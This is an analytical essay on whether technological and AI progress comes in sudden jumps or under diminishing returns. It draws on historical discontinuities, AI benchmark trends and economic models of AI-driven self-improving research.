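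Transatlantic flight shows how steady progress can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners of that decade. Aeroplanes then improved in speed and range, but they could not break the speed record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. When two British airmen did this in 1919, they crossed about four times as fast as the fastest liner. Aeroplanes had been improving much faster than ships for years, so anyone who followed both could have predicted the jump.

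The size of a jump also depends on the curve that researchers draw through the earlier points. The tonnage of British warships made eleven jumps between 1637 and 1876 if the earlier trend is treated as exponential, but none if it is treated as a curve that steepens towards a vertical line. Using the steeper curve also shrinks the *Great Eastern*'s jump from about 400 years of progress to 11 or 13.

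Two of the trends concerned AI, and neither contained a jump of more than ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in the image-recognition contest that AlexNet won in 2012, for which the researchers had only two earlier years of results. But measuring jumps in years sets a high bar when progress is fast, so AlexNet could transform its field while being only a few years ahead of the trend. A ten-year jump is a gain of about 10% in a field that improves by 1% a year, but a thousandfold gain in a field where performance doubles every year.

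Grace also noticed that jumps tend to accompany lasting changes of pace. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. The highest temperature at which a material was known to superconduct rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. Grace calls the pattern a quick observation that needs checking, and there are exceptions. For example, Egyptian builders raised the record height for a structure from 62.5 to 146.5 metres in about a century, but then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

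### The atomic bomb, measured five ways

rwallace directly addressed the best-known jump in the study, accepting a millionfold jump in energy per kilogram but denying a jump in effects.

AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* compares explosives by how many kilograms of TNT would match one kilogram of each. This figure doubled twice over roughly a thousand years, from about 0.5 for gunpowder to about 2 for the best chemical explosives of the 1940s. For the Nagasaki bomb it was about 4,500, another eleven doublings, which would have taken about 5,600 years at one doubling every 500 years. AI Impacts' more exact data put the jump at around 7,000 years. The bomb's 4,500 is far below rwallace's million because AI Impacts used the weight of the complete bomb, which was more than four tonnes and included only about six kilograms of plutonium.

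AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* explains the jump in explosive power by noting that nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, so even the worst nuclear weapon anyone could have built first would have been far more powerful than any chemical explosive. On this account, crossing the threshold that Fermi crossed was necessary for a bomb, but the size of the jump came from the change in energy source.

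Early atomic bombs did not make explosive power cheaper, however. In 2014 dollars, TNT cost about $10,500 a ton in 1920, while an early atomic bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, not counting the factories. Spreading the cost of the whole project over the nine bombs that the United States had apparently built by mid-1946 gives about $111,000 a ton, roughly ten times the price of TNT. The evidence is thin, because the $16,800 figure goes back to an anecdote in which the pilot of the Nagasaki mission told an admiral that the bomb had cost about $25 million, and the price of TNT leaves out the casing and everything else in an ordinary bomb.

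For deaths, rwallace cites 90,000 to 166,000 at Hiroshima and more than 100,000 in the March 1945 raid on Tokyo. The totals are similar, but Hiroshima had far fewer people. *Tokyo vs. Hiroshima* (Wellerstein, 2014) notes that the raid killed at most 7% of the roughly 1.5 million people living in the targeted parts of Tokyo. The bomb killed between 26% and 46% of Hiroshima's roughly 345,000 inhabitants. Wellerstein also estimated the effect of dropping the Hiroshima bomb on Tokyo, by combining a map of Tokyo's population density with the death rates at various distances from the Hiroshima explosion. He found that the bomb would have destroyed about a third of the area that the fires burned, but killed two to four times as many people.

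The firebombing of Tokyo was also an extreme case. According to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, the raid burned fifteen square miles, while an attack of similar size on Nagoya two days later burned two. rwallace compared Hiroshima, the first atomic bombing, with Tokyo, the deadliest firebombing raid.

| Measure | Tokyo raid, or chemical explosives | Hiroshima, or early atomic bombs |
|---|---|---|
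| Energy per kilogram (TNT = 1) | about 2 | about 4,500 |
| Cost per ton of TNT replaced | $10,500 | $16,800 to $111,000 |
| People killed | 80,000 to over 100,000 | 90,000 to 166,000 |
| Share of people in the target area killed | up to 7% | 26% to 46% |
| Aircraft that carried the bombs | over 330 | 1 |

Even so, America's total power to destroy cities did not jump in August 1945. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that matching the damage and casualties at Hiroshima would have taken 220 bombers carrying 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs. American planes dropped about 42,700 tons on Japan in July 1945, about twenty times as much. The nine atomic bombs built by mid-1946 would together have matched less than half of that month's bombing.

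These figures also show diminishing returns to the energy of a single explosion. The Hiroshima bomb released as much energy as 15,000 tons of TNT but did only as much damage as 2,100 tons of conventional bombs. A single explosion wastes much of its energy on buildings it has already flattened, while many small bombs spread the damage.

So the atomic bomb was a jump in energy per kilogram and in what one aircraft could do, but not in destruction per dollar. Cost is the fairest test of rwallace's law, because the law relates capability to the resources spent on it, and by that test the bomb is not a counterexample. But the first bombs were also the most expensive. AI Impacts puts the cost under a 2013 American plan at roughly $400 per ton of TNT replaced, about a fortieth of the early figure. And a country defending itself in 1945 needed to know how many bombers it could let through and still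 survive, which might be a few if they carried ordinary bombs but was zero if they carried atomic bombs.

### Farming, industry and computing

A commenter on the 2010 essay complained that it ignored the transitions to agriculture, industry and computing. Robin Hanson treats the first two as changes between growth modes, which are long periods of roughly steady exponential growth. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering, about every 900 years once they farmed, and about every 15 years after industry spread. Growth therefore became roughly 250 times as fast at the first change and 60 times as fast at the second. A third change on that scale would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

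The same history can be read as one smooth acceleration. The economist Michael Kremer argued in 1993 that a larger population produces more inventions, which allow the population to grow further. If the growth rate is proportional to the number of people, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. If one doubling takes 900 years, the next six take 450, 225, 113, 56, 28 and 14 years, so growth goes from the pace of farming to the pace of industry without separate modes.

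Angus Maddison's estimates of world output do include such intermediate growth rates. They imply a doubling time of about 215 years between 1500 and 1820, 73 years between 1820 and 1870, 33 years between 1870 and 1913, and 15 years between 1950 and 1973. These figures fit the view that growth accelerated smoothly, but they don't refute Hanson, because one growth mode can take over gradually while the previous one continues. The estimates for early centuries are also partly guesswork, so they can't settle the question.

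Smooth acceleration is also hard to extrapolate, because the doubling times soon become impossibly short. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted such a curve to world population and calculated that it would become infinite on 13 November 2026. Population growth began to slow within about ten years of their paper. Output growth has slowed as well. At its average growth rate from 1973 to 2000, output took about 23 years to double, by Maddison's figures.

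AI Impacts' measure would probably not count the Industrial Revolution as a jump. In an average year between 1950 and 1973, the world economy grew by as much as it would have in about sixty years at the farming era's growth rate. But growth had been speeding up for centuries, so anyone who kept updating the trend would have found no single year very surprising, even though the economy had completely left its old trend.

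The two economic transitions, to farming and to industry, matter less to the argument from diminishing returns than the commenter supposed. They made people, tools and energy multiply faster, and output rose with them. A sceptic can accept this and still hold that each doubling of resources brings the same gain, but that rule doesn't limit how fast resources can double.

Computing shows a clearer break in a single technology. The economist William Nordhaus found in 2007 that computing performance had improved at least 1.7 trillion-fold since manual calculation, with a major break in the trend around the Second World War. World output shows no similar break, and it grew more slowly in the decades when computers spread than in the decades before. Sceptics can fairly cite this as a case where an enormous gain in one input brought a modest gain overall.

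Some critics think the search for breaks is misguided, because with enough hindsight a researcher can nearly always find some quantity that rose smoothly. European and American shipbuilding improved over generations, but this was little help to the Japanese government when American steam warships arrived off its coast in 1853. The critics would rather ask whether a change came too fast for the people it affected to respond. That is a better question for a government making plans, but it is different from whether capability grew faster than resources, and we can't answer it by finding a smooth trend.

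### Leaps on single AI tests

The newest AI systems have made very large gains on particular tests. ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, puts a model in unfamiliar, game-like environments where it has to work out the rules for itself. People can solve every environment. The best AI score at release was about 0.5%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September.

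That last score comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, so it is the fairest one to compare with the earlier scores. On the same day, the same model scored 99.9% with another harness that used context-management features designed by OpenAI. The difference in software therefore accounted for 37 points.

AI Impacts' method can't be used to calculate how many years of progress the rise to 62.7% represents, because it needs at least two earlier points to establish a trend and the first models to take the test scored barely above zero. AI Impacts excludes first rises from zero for a similar reason, since every new kind of product goes from none to one and any rise from zero is infinitely large compared with the progress before it.

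Whether the rise was speeding up depends on the scale, as it did for chess. In percentage points it sped up, because the two gains were about equal but the first took four months and the second only six weeks. If we treat the scores as success rates and convert them to odds, the first gain multiplied the odds by 86 and the second by about four. On that scale, monthly progress slowed down.

Designers also favour tests that current models fail, much as AI Impacts looked for technologies that seemed likely to have jumped. A collection of recent tests will therefore show more jumps than a random sample of the things people want from AI.

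This objection applies less to trends in a practical field. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that two models had exceeded its trends for cyber tasks. Two such results could be random variation, a one-off jump or the start of faster growth. AI Impacts' rule was to ignore a single surprising point but begin a new, steeper trend after two in a row. Under that rule, the Institute's results suggest faster growth, though only later models can confirm it.

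### Longer tasks and the case for a plateau

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures AI progress by the length of the tasks that models can complete. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records which tasks each model completes. It then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the time people needed. The model's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which that chance is 50%. A time horizon can show exponential growth because it has no upper limit, unlike a test score, which stops at 100%.

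In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), the horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The horizon had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, a pace that multiplies it by about 3.6 a year. Since 2024 it had doubled every 89 days, which multiplies it by about 17 a year. Later estimates put the recent doubling time at around four months, which would multiply it by about eight a year.

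This too is a change of pace without a jump in AI Impacts' sense. If horizons double every seven months, ten years of progress multiplies them by about 145,000. For a jump that large, a model that could do one-hour tasks would have to be followed by one that could do tasks that take a person seventy working years.

The measurements also become unreliable for the most capable models. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling choice, which cut its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. It then estimated Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at "at least 16 hours" and warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, because too few of them are that long. These tasks might not distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 200, so METR's record can't show whether progress has jumped, continued or slowed since the spring of 2026.

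Even the earlier part of the record can be read in more than one way. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's results for 15 leading models up to November 2025. The S-curve matched the horizons more closely than METR's exponential did, and it was steepest in June 2025, which would mean progress had already begun to level off.

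The S-curve's closer match is weaker evidence than it seems, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They minimised squared errors in minutes, while METR minimised them in the logarithm, which gives the same percentage error equal weight for every model. In minutes, a 10% error on a 160-minute horizon counts sixteen times as much as a 100% error on a four-minute one, so the S-curve was fitted mainly to the newest few models. It also has an extra parameter, and Ge and colleagues had no later results to check it against.

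Later results contradicted it. An S-curve of this kind reaches half its final height at its steepest point. In the data that Ge and colleagues used, no model released by June 2025 had a horizon of two hours, so their curve implies a ceiling of about four hours or less. Within months, METR had estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, as well as the 16 hours or more for Mythos Preview. METR had revised its tasks in the meantime, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

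The second model treats a system's ability as the strength of the basic language model multiplied by a boost from training it to reason, and gives each part its own S-curve. On this fit, basic models improved fastest around November 2024, and the reasoning boost was due to grow fastest around June 2026. After that, overall ability levels off unless a new source of improvement arrives. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026, by which time METR's tasks could no longer be used to distinguish the two.

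Ge and colleagues proved a theorem about the product of several S-curves to show how a plateau could follow apparently exponential growth. If three curves each grow by a factor of 2.7 per period in their early stage, their product at first grows about twentyfold per period. It grows about 7.4-fold after one curve levels off, 2.7-fold after two do, and not at all after all three do. Growth can speed up again only if a new component is added. Reasoning models, which arrived in 2024, could be one such component, which would fit METR's faster doubling since then.

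This matters for sudden jumps as much as for plateaus. If a steady trend consists of separate breakthroughs that happened to be well spaced, its smoothness is little help in predicting the next one, which could be late or unusually large. Ge and colleagues say that only knowledge of the field can settle whether another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning is coming, and they also consider continued exponential growth plausible.

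### What a steady index can show

A combined index avoids relying on any one test. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty and steepness. A model's expected score on a test then follows an S-curve as its ability passes the test's difficulty. The index can therefore place models evaluated on different tests on one scale, provided enough of the tests overlap.

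On this index the best model scored 125.8 in March 2023 (GPT-4), 150 in August 2025 (GPT-5) and 167 in September 2026 (GPT-6 Astra). Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score rose by around 15 points a year after April 2024, about 90% faster than before. An update in September 2026 put the pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year. GPT-6 Astra scored 17 points higher than GPT-5 about 13 months later, which puts it less than two months ahead of either trend. The best score on the index stayed close to its trend in the same year that scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to 62.7%.

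The two results are compatible, because single skills can leap while a total stays smooth. A large jump on one test can also correspond to a small rise in the index. At 15 points a year, the index would have risen about seven points between March and September 2026. Going from 0.5% to 62.7% multiplies the odds of success by about 335. If each index point multiplied the odds on that test by 2.3, seven points would be enough to produce that jump. Epoch uses the models' own scores to estimate how steeply success on each test rises with ability, so a sudden rise can be counted as a sign of an unusually steep test instead of a sudden gain in ability. A leap on many tests at once would move the index much more.

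No model's score on the index has risen well above the line, which is good evidence that no model has suddenly become far better at nearly everything the tests cover. The index is weaker evidence about abilities that few tests cover, such as managing a long project or inventing a new research method.

As with chess ratings, practical effects can grow unevenly even when the index rises in a straight line. A gain of 15 points a year could make models steadily more useful, or it could add almost no usefulness for years and then a great deal once models become reliable enough to work unsupervised.

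Finally, the index is plotted against time, whereas diminishing returns concern resources, which have grown very quickly. According to a count that Tom's Hardware reported in 2026, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for the year, 77% more than in 2025. Much of this pays for running models and for other services rather than for training, but it shows that companies' budgets were growing while the index rose by a steady 14 or 15 points a year.

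This is roughly what rwallace's rule predicts. Ord cites fourfold annual growth in training computation, or two doublings a year, so 15 points a year is 7.5 points per doubling. If computation only doubled each year and nothing else changed, the index would rise by 7.5 points a year, and the line would bend even though returns per doubling stayed the same. Returns per doubling could also fall while faster growth in spending kept the line straight. The speed-up of 2024 may likewise have come from more computation, from better methods such as training models to reason, or from both. Separating these causes would require plotting the index against the computation used for each model, which the leading companies now seldom publish.

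## Can self-improvement overcome diminishing returns?

In the discussion under *The Curve of Capability*, Perplexed asked rwallace how the world would look different if the essay were wrong. rwallace proposed looking at cases where the output of a process improves the process itself. For example, programmers write better programming tools, engineers design chips on computers, and around 1980 a program called Eurisko revised its own rules for making discoveries. Such feedback loops should bring sustained faster-than-exponential improvement if the essay was wrong, but at best steady exponential improvement if it was right. rwallace said that all the evidence up to 2010 supported the essay.

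That evidence was weak, because people still did most of the thinking in these loops. A faster chip helps engineers simulate the next one, but doesn't increase the number of engineers. If an AI could do all the research needed to improve itself, each gain in its efficiency would let the same hardware run more AI researchers. Whether growth would then be faster than exponential depends on how quickly further improvements become harder to find.

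### Growth equations

In 2018 the computer scientist Ed Felten wrote in *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows faster than exponentially. World population did for long stretches, but its growth later slowed. In his next post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, Felten assumed that designing machines has the same logarithmic returns as playing chess. A machine's intelligence, I, would then grow at a rate proportional to log I. Over a time T, it would grow roughly as T log T, barely faster than linearly. If the rate equals the natural logarithm of I, doubling from 1,000 takes about 137 units of time, and doubling from one million takes about 70,000. Felten found it very plausible that machine design works this way, but said that nobody can know for sure.

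His equation also assumes that design work adds to intelligence in fixed amounts, whereas many improvements in computing are percentages. A better training method might save 10% of the computation for both small and large models. If the percentage gain grows with log I, then log I grows exponentially. A machine whose intelligence rises from 10 to 100 in one period would reach 10,000 in the next and 100 million in the third. This growth is faster than exponential, while growth under his equation is almost linear, even though both equations assume logarithmic returns to intelligence.

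The percentage version leaves out the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, expresses that difficulty as a single number, r. This is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort (all the relevant research done so far). Efficiency therefore follows a power law, proportional to R^r, where R is cumulative research effort.

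Doubling efficiency multiplies R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But each doubling lets the same hardware run twice as many AI researchers. The next doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2, or 2^(1/r − 1), times as long as the last.

| r | Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time needed, compared with the previous doubling | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes a month |
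|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | × 4 | × 2 | 85 years |
| 0.8 | × 2.38 | × 1.19 | 25 months |
| 1 | × 2 | × 1 | 10 months |
| 1.2 | × 1.78 | × 0.89 | 6.3 months |
| 2 | × 1.41 | × 0.71 | 3.3 months |

Research becomes harder in every row. When r is 1.2, each doubling takes 78% more research than the last, but twice as many researchers share the work and finish it in 11% less time. Because each doubling is shorter than the last by the same proportion, infinitely many fit into about nine months in the equation. When r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and growth gradually slows. Steady exponential growth, the best outcome that rwallace expected, requires r to be exactly 1 if hardware is fixed and AI does all the research.

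Over a limited range, however, it matters less whether r is above or below 1. Ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times as efficient, take six months when r is 1.2 and about two years when it is 0.8, which is still very fast. Only at a much lower value, such as 0.5, would the same gain take a lifetime.

These results assume that AI does all the research, that r stays constant, and that doubling the number of AI researchers doubles their output. If the researchers duplicated one another's work, so that doubling their number raised their output by only 60%, r would have to exceed about 1.5 for growth to accelerate. The most important assumption is that the researchers have enough computing power for their experiments.

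### How large r might be

Researchers can estimate r before AI takes over the work by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in human research effort. Eth and Davidson rely mainly on estimates by Epoch AI, which measured effort by the number of researchers in a field. For image recognition, the central estimate is 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4, so even the most relevant estimate is compatible with either outcome. The central estimates for other fields are 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a method for making the best use of limited resources), 1.6 for the amount of data that reinforcement learning requires, and 3.5 for programs that solve large logic puzzles.

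Eth and Davidson then adjust these figures upwards. The estimates for training efficiency leave out separate advances that multiply its benefits, such as better ways of using a finished model, and also leave out most new capabilities. Each omission might double r, so their best guess is about 1 to 4. They reduce this to between 0.5 and 2 for an AI with a fixed amount of hardware, because past researchers had rapidly growing computing power to experiment with.

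Across that final range in the table, the time needed for a thousandfold gain runs from 85 years to just over three months. The adjustments are also judgements rather than measurements. Eth and Davidson think an explosion is reasonably likely if hardware is fixed and nobody intervenes, but they say nobody can be confident either way.

Progress might continue even if hardware stays fixed. With more efficient algorithms, each experiment needs less computation, so the same computers can run more of them. AI researchers could also remove errors before an experiment starts, stop it once the answer is clear, and learn more from small models, as OpenAI did when it forecast GPT-4's performance. Some improvements, such as better prompts, need little computation to test.

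Training time is another obstacle, because a large model can take months to train. Suppose a run takes two months and researchers then make training 30 times as efficient. They could finish the next run in a third of the time and still use ten times as much effective compute. If every run took a third as long as the one before, any number of runs would fit into three months. But researchers would have to find another thirtyfold gain for each generation, in less and less time. With only a threefold gain, they could cut the training time to a third or triple the effective compute, but not both.

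### Harder ideas and bottlenecks

In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that there is too little evidence that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easy fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. For example, every billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty new drugs approved in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Thorstad grants that AI might cope better than people with a large stock of existing knowledge, but says that new discoveries would still become harder to make.

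Thorstad is right that improvements get harder to find, but falling progress per researcher doesn't by itself prevent acceleration. As *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes, progress can speed up in calendar time even while each improvement takes more work, provided that the amount of work grows fast enough. The equation for r already includes this rising difficulty, and Thorstad acknowledges that many models of an intelligence explosion do too, so the dispute is about how fast the difficulty rises.

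His main example from computing suggests that it can rise quite slowly. Between 1971 and 2014, the research effort needed to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years grew eighteenfold. Annual effort therefore doubled about four times while the number of transistors doubled about 21 times, or roughly five times for each doubling of effort. Eth and Davidson cite similar estimates of r for computing hardware, about 7 historically and about 5 for the graphics chips used in AI, though they think these may be too high.

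Hardware progress did not accelerate explosively despite these values, because chips did not do the research that improved them and factories took years to build. The semiconductor record is evidence that research becomes harder, but it does not show that a fully automated loop would fail to accelerate. If improving AI software turned out to be more like discovering drugs, acceleration would be much less likely.

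Thorstad has a stronger case against some arguments for an explosion. The philosopher David Chalmers proposed that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His example was Alan Turing, whose modest advantage over an average person, in Chalmers's view, made the difference between designing a computer and designing nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easiest discoveries were still available. It can't show that the relationship will hold through many rounds of self-improvement. Critics made the same objection to rwallace's extrapolation, and it applies equally to extrapolations that predict an explosion.

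Yudkowsky points out that an AI could reinvest its gains in its own brain, which people could never do. This is a reason to expect AI to improve faster than civilisation has, but it doesn't provide a value for r. Yudkowsky himself says that people lack a strong grasp of how hard it is to improve a general AI.

He also uses Fermi's pile to separate the strength of feedback from its speed. About 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the slow breakdown of fission products. Without them, k would have been 0.9946 instead of 1.0006, and the reaction would have died out. If the immediate neutrons alone had given a k of 1.0006, the neutron level would have doubled every tenth of a second instead of every two minutes. Similarly, AI progress might sustain itself only through a slow loop that includes new chip factories, or through a much faster loop that needs only software.

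Thorstad's other main objection is that a single bottleneck can slow the whole process. Even if AI designed better chips in a day, people or machines would still have to mine materials, build factories and supply power. Yudkowsky answers objections of this kind by arguing that an AI, unlike a heap of uranium, can look for a way around whatever blocks it. That is a reason to expect AI to get around some bottlenecks, but others may be unavoidable.

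Algorithms could also create a bottleneck. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) discusses evidence that many algorithmic advances help mainly in very large training runs. In an extreme version, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computation used in training. If T is 1,000, raising A from 10 to 1,000 increases capability a hundredfold, but raising A further has no effect unless T also increases. However, Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large runs because their computing power kept growing. With fixed hardware, they might have looked for different ones.

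Both sides agree that growth must eventually stop. r would be zero at the physical limit of what fixed hardware can do. Thorstad thinks progress will slow long before AI is orders of magnitude beyond people. Eth and Davidson see no reason for the limit to lie just above human level, since humans are probably only the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent possible.

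### The feedback loop in 2026

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, tried to measure whether the loop was already strong enough to sustain itself, meaning that AI progress would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stopped growing. They multiplied three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product exceeds 1.

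The first quantity, which plays the same role as r, is the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Both roughly tripled each year, so the ratio is about 1. The second is the extra research effort from a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third is the number of index points gained when effective compute grows by a factor of 2.72, and it is about 6.5. The product of the three therefore exceeds 1 only if each index point raises research effort by more than about 15%.

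To see why, suppose software becomes 10% more efficient, which adds about 0.6 points to the index. If each point raises research effort by 15%, effort rises by nearly 10%, which is just enough to keep efficiency growing at the same percentage rate. If effort rose by less, progress would slow.

To estimate the actual figure, Cunningham and colleagues compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with its later Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 16 points higher. They assumed that AI gave little help with engineering at the start of this period. By spring 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, well short of 15%. Cunningham and colleagues think even 9% is probably too high, because workers tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and because human labour is only one part of research.

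Self-reported gains may be unreliable. In a trial that METR published in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI tools, yet they believed the tools had made them about 20% faster. In a METR survey from early 2026, technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Even a twofold gain over the same 16 points would be only about 4% a point.

But the threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues mention another estimate, that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year if all kinds of software improvement are counted. If research effort still tripled each year, the first quantity would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% a point. The fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported would then be enough. So whether the loop is too weak depends on which published estimate is used.

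The calculation also averages over a period in which AI became much more useful for research. Cunningham and colleagues think the loop is getting stronger, and they cite several figures that the companies reported about themselves:

- Anthropic said that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview made a better choice than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.
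- OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing spent on running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

None of these figures measures how much faster AI itself improved. Engineers can merge more code without making more discoveries, and the growth in OpenAI's computing share shows how much the company used AI, not how much it gained. The recent speed-up in METR's time horizons doesn't settle the question either, because companies were also adding staff and hardware. As of September 2026, rwallace's test had not refuted the essay, but the test was still incomplete because people were still part of the process.

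Cunningham and colleagues also describe how a real acceleration could stop early. AI is likely to be better at improving some parts of model training than others. Suppose one process accounts for half the computation. By Amdahl's law, if AI made that process a thousand times as efficient, the total computation would still fall by only about half. Progress would surge and then stall, and an observer during the surge might mistake it for the start of an explosion.

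Progress could also accelerate in a narrow set of abilities, because self-improvement requires only those that help with AI research. Improvements to a program's speed are easy to check automatically, so AI might become extremely good at making programs faster while improving slowly at running a business or treating patients. A narrow acceleration could still spread to other abilities if it led to a general advance, such as a way for models to learn from far fewer examples.

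However, the 15% threshold doesn't account for the extra revenue that better AI earns, which companies can spend on computing power and data to build still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues left out this loop because it works more slowly, but including it would lower the threshold. Sceptics who rely on the cost of computing power therefore have to consider how much of that cost AI revenue could cover.

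### Acceleration that looks like a jump

The equation for r has no discontinuities, and Eth and Davidson stress that their case rests on ordinary software improvements that feed into one another, not on a sudden leap in ability. Progress can still look abrupt. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes a month, efficiency grows twofold in the first month, about threefold in the second and about twelvefold in the third. The total gain after three months would be 68-fold, while a forecaster who extended the first month's pace would expect only an eightfold gain.

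Whether this counts as a jump depends on what the gain is measured against. The gain is far above the earlier trend over time, but it lies exactly on a straight line when plotted against cumulative research on a log-log graph. It is an extreme jump relative to hardware, because nobody has added any computing power. An outsider who saw a new model only every three months would also miss the steps in between.

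AI research could speed up steeply even before AI does all of it. If AI works much faster than people, the work left to people limits the pace, so research could be twice as fast when AI does half the work and ten times as fast when it does 90%. Limited computing power for experiments would reduce the speedup.

Eth and Davidson's ballpark estimate is that full automation might cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two. But the first AI able to do all the work might need a lot of computation to run. If it took thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do only as much as a few thousand experts.

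Companies could look for acceleration by checking whether efficiency grows faster while their staff and computing power stay the same. Outsiders have much less data. Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures on how much companies spend on running AI for research, and they ask companies to publish them. Even with good data, acceleration could be hard to detect early. If the first doubling takes 30 days, the next two take about 27 and 24 days when r is 1.2, and about 36 and 42 days when it is 0.8. Ordinary variation in research could hide such differences at first, and the software would already be eight times as efficient by the end of the third doubling.
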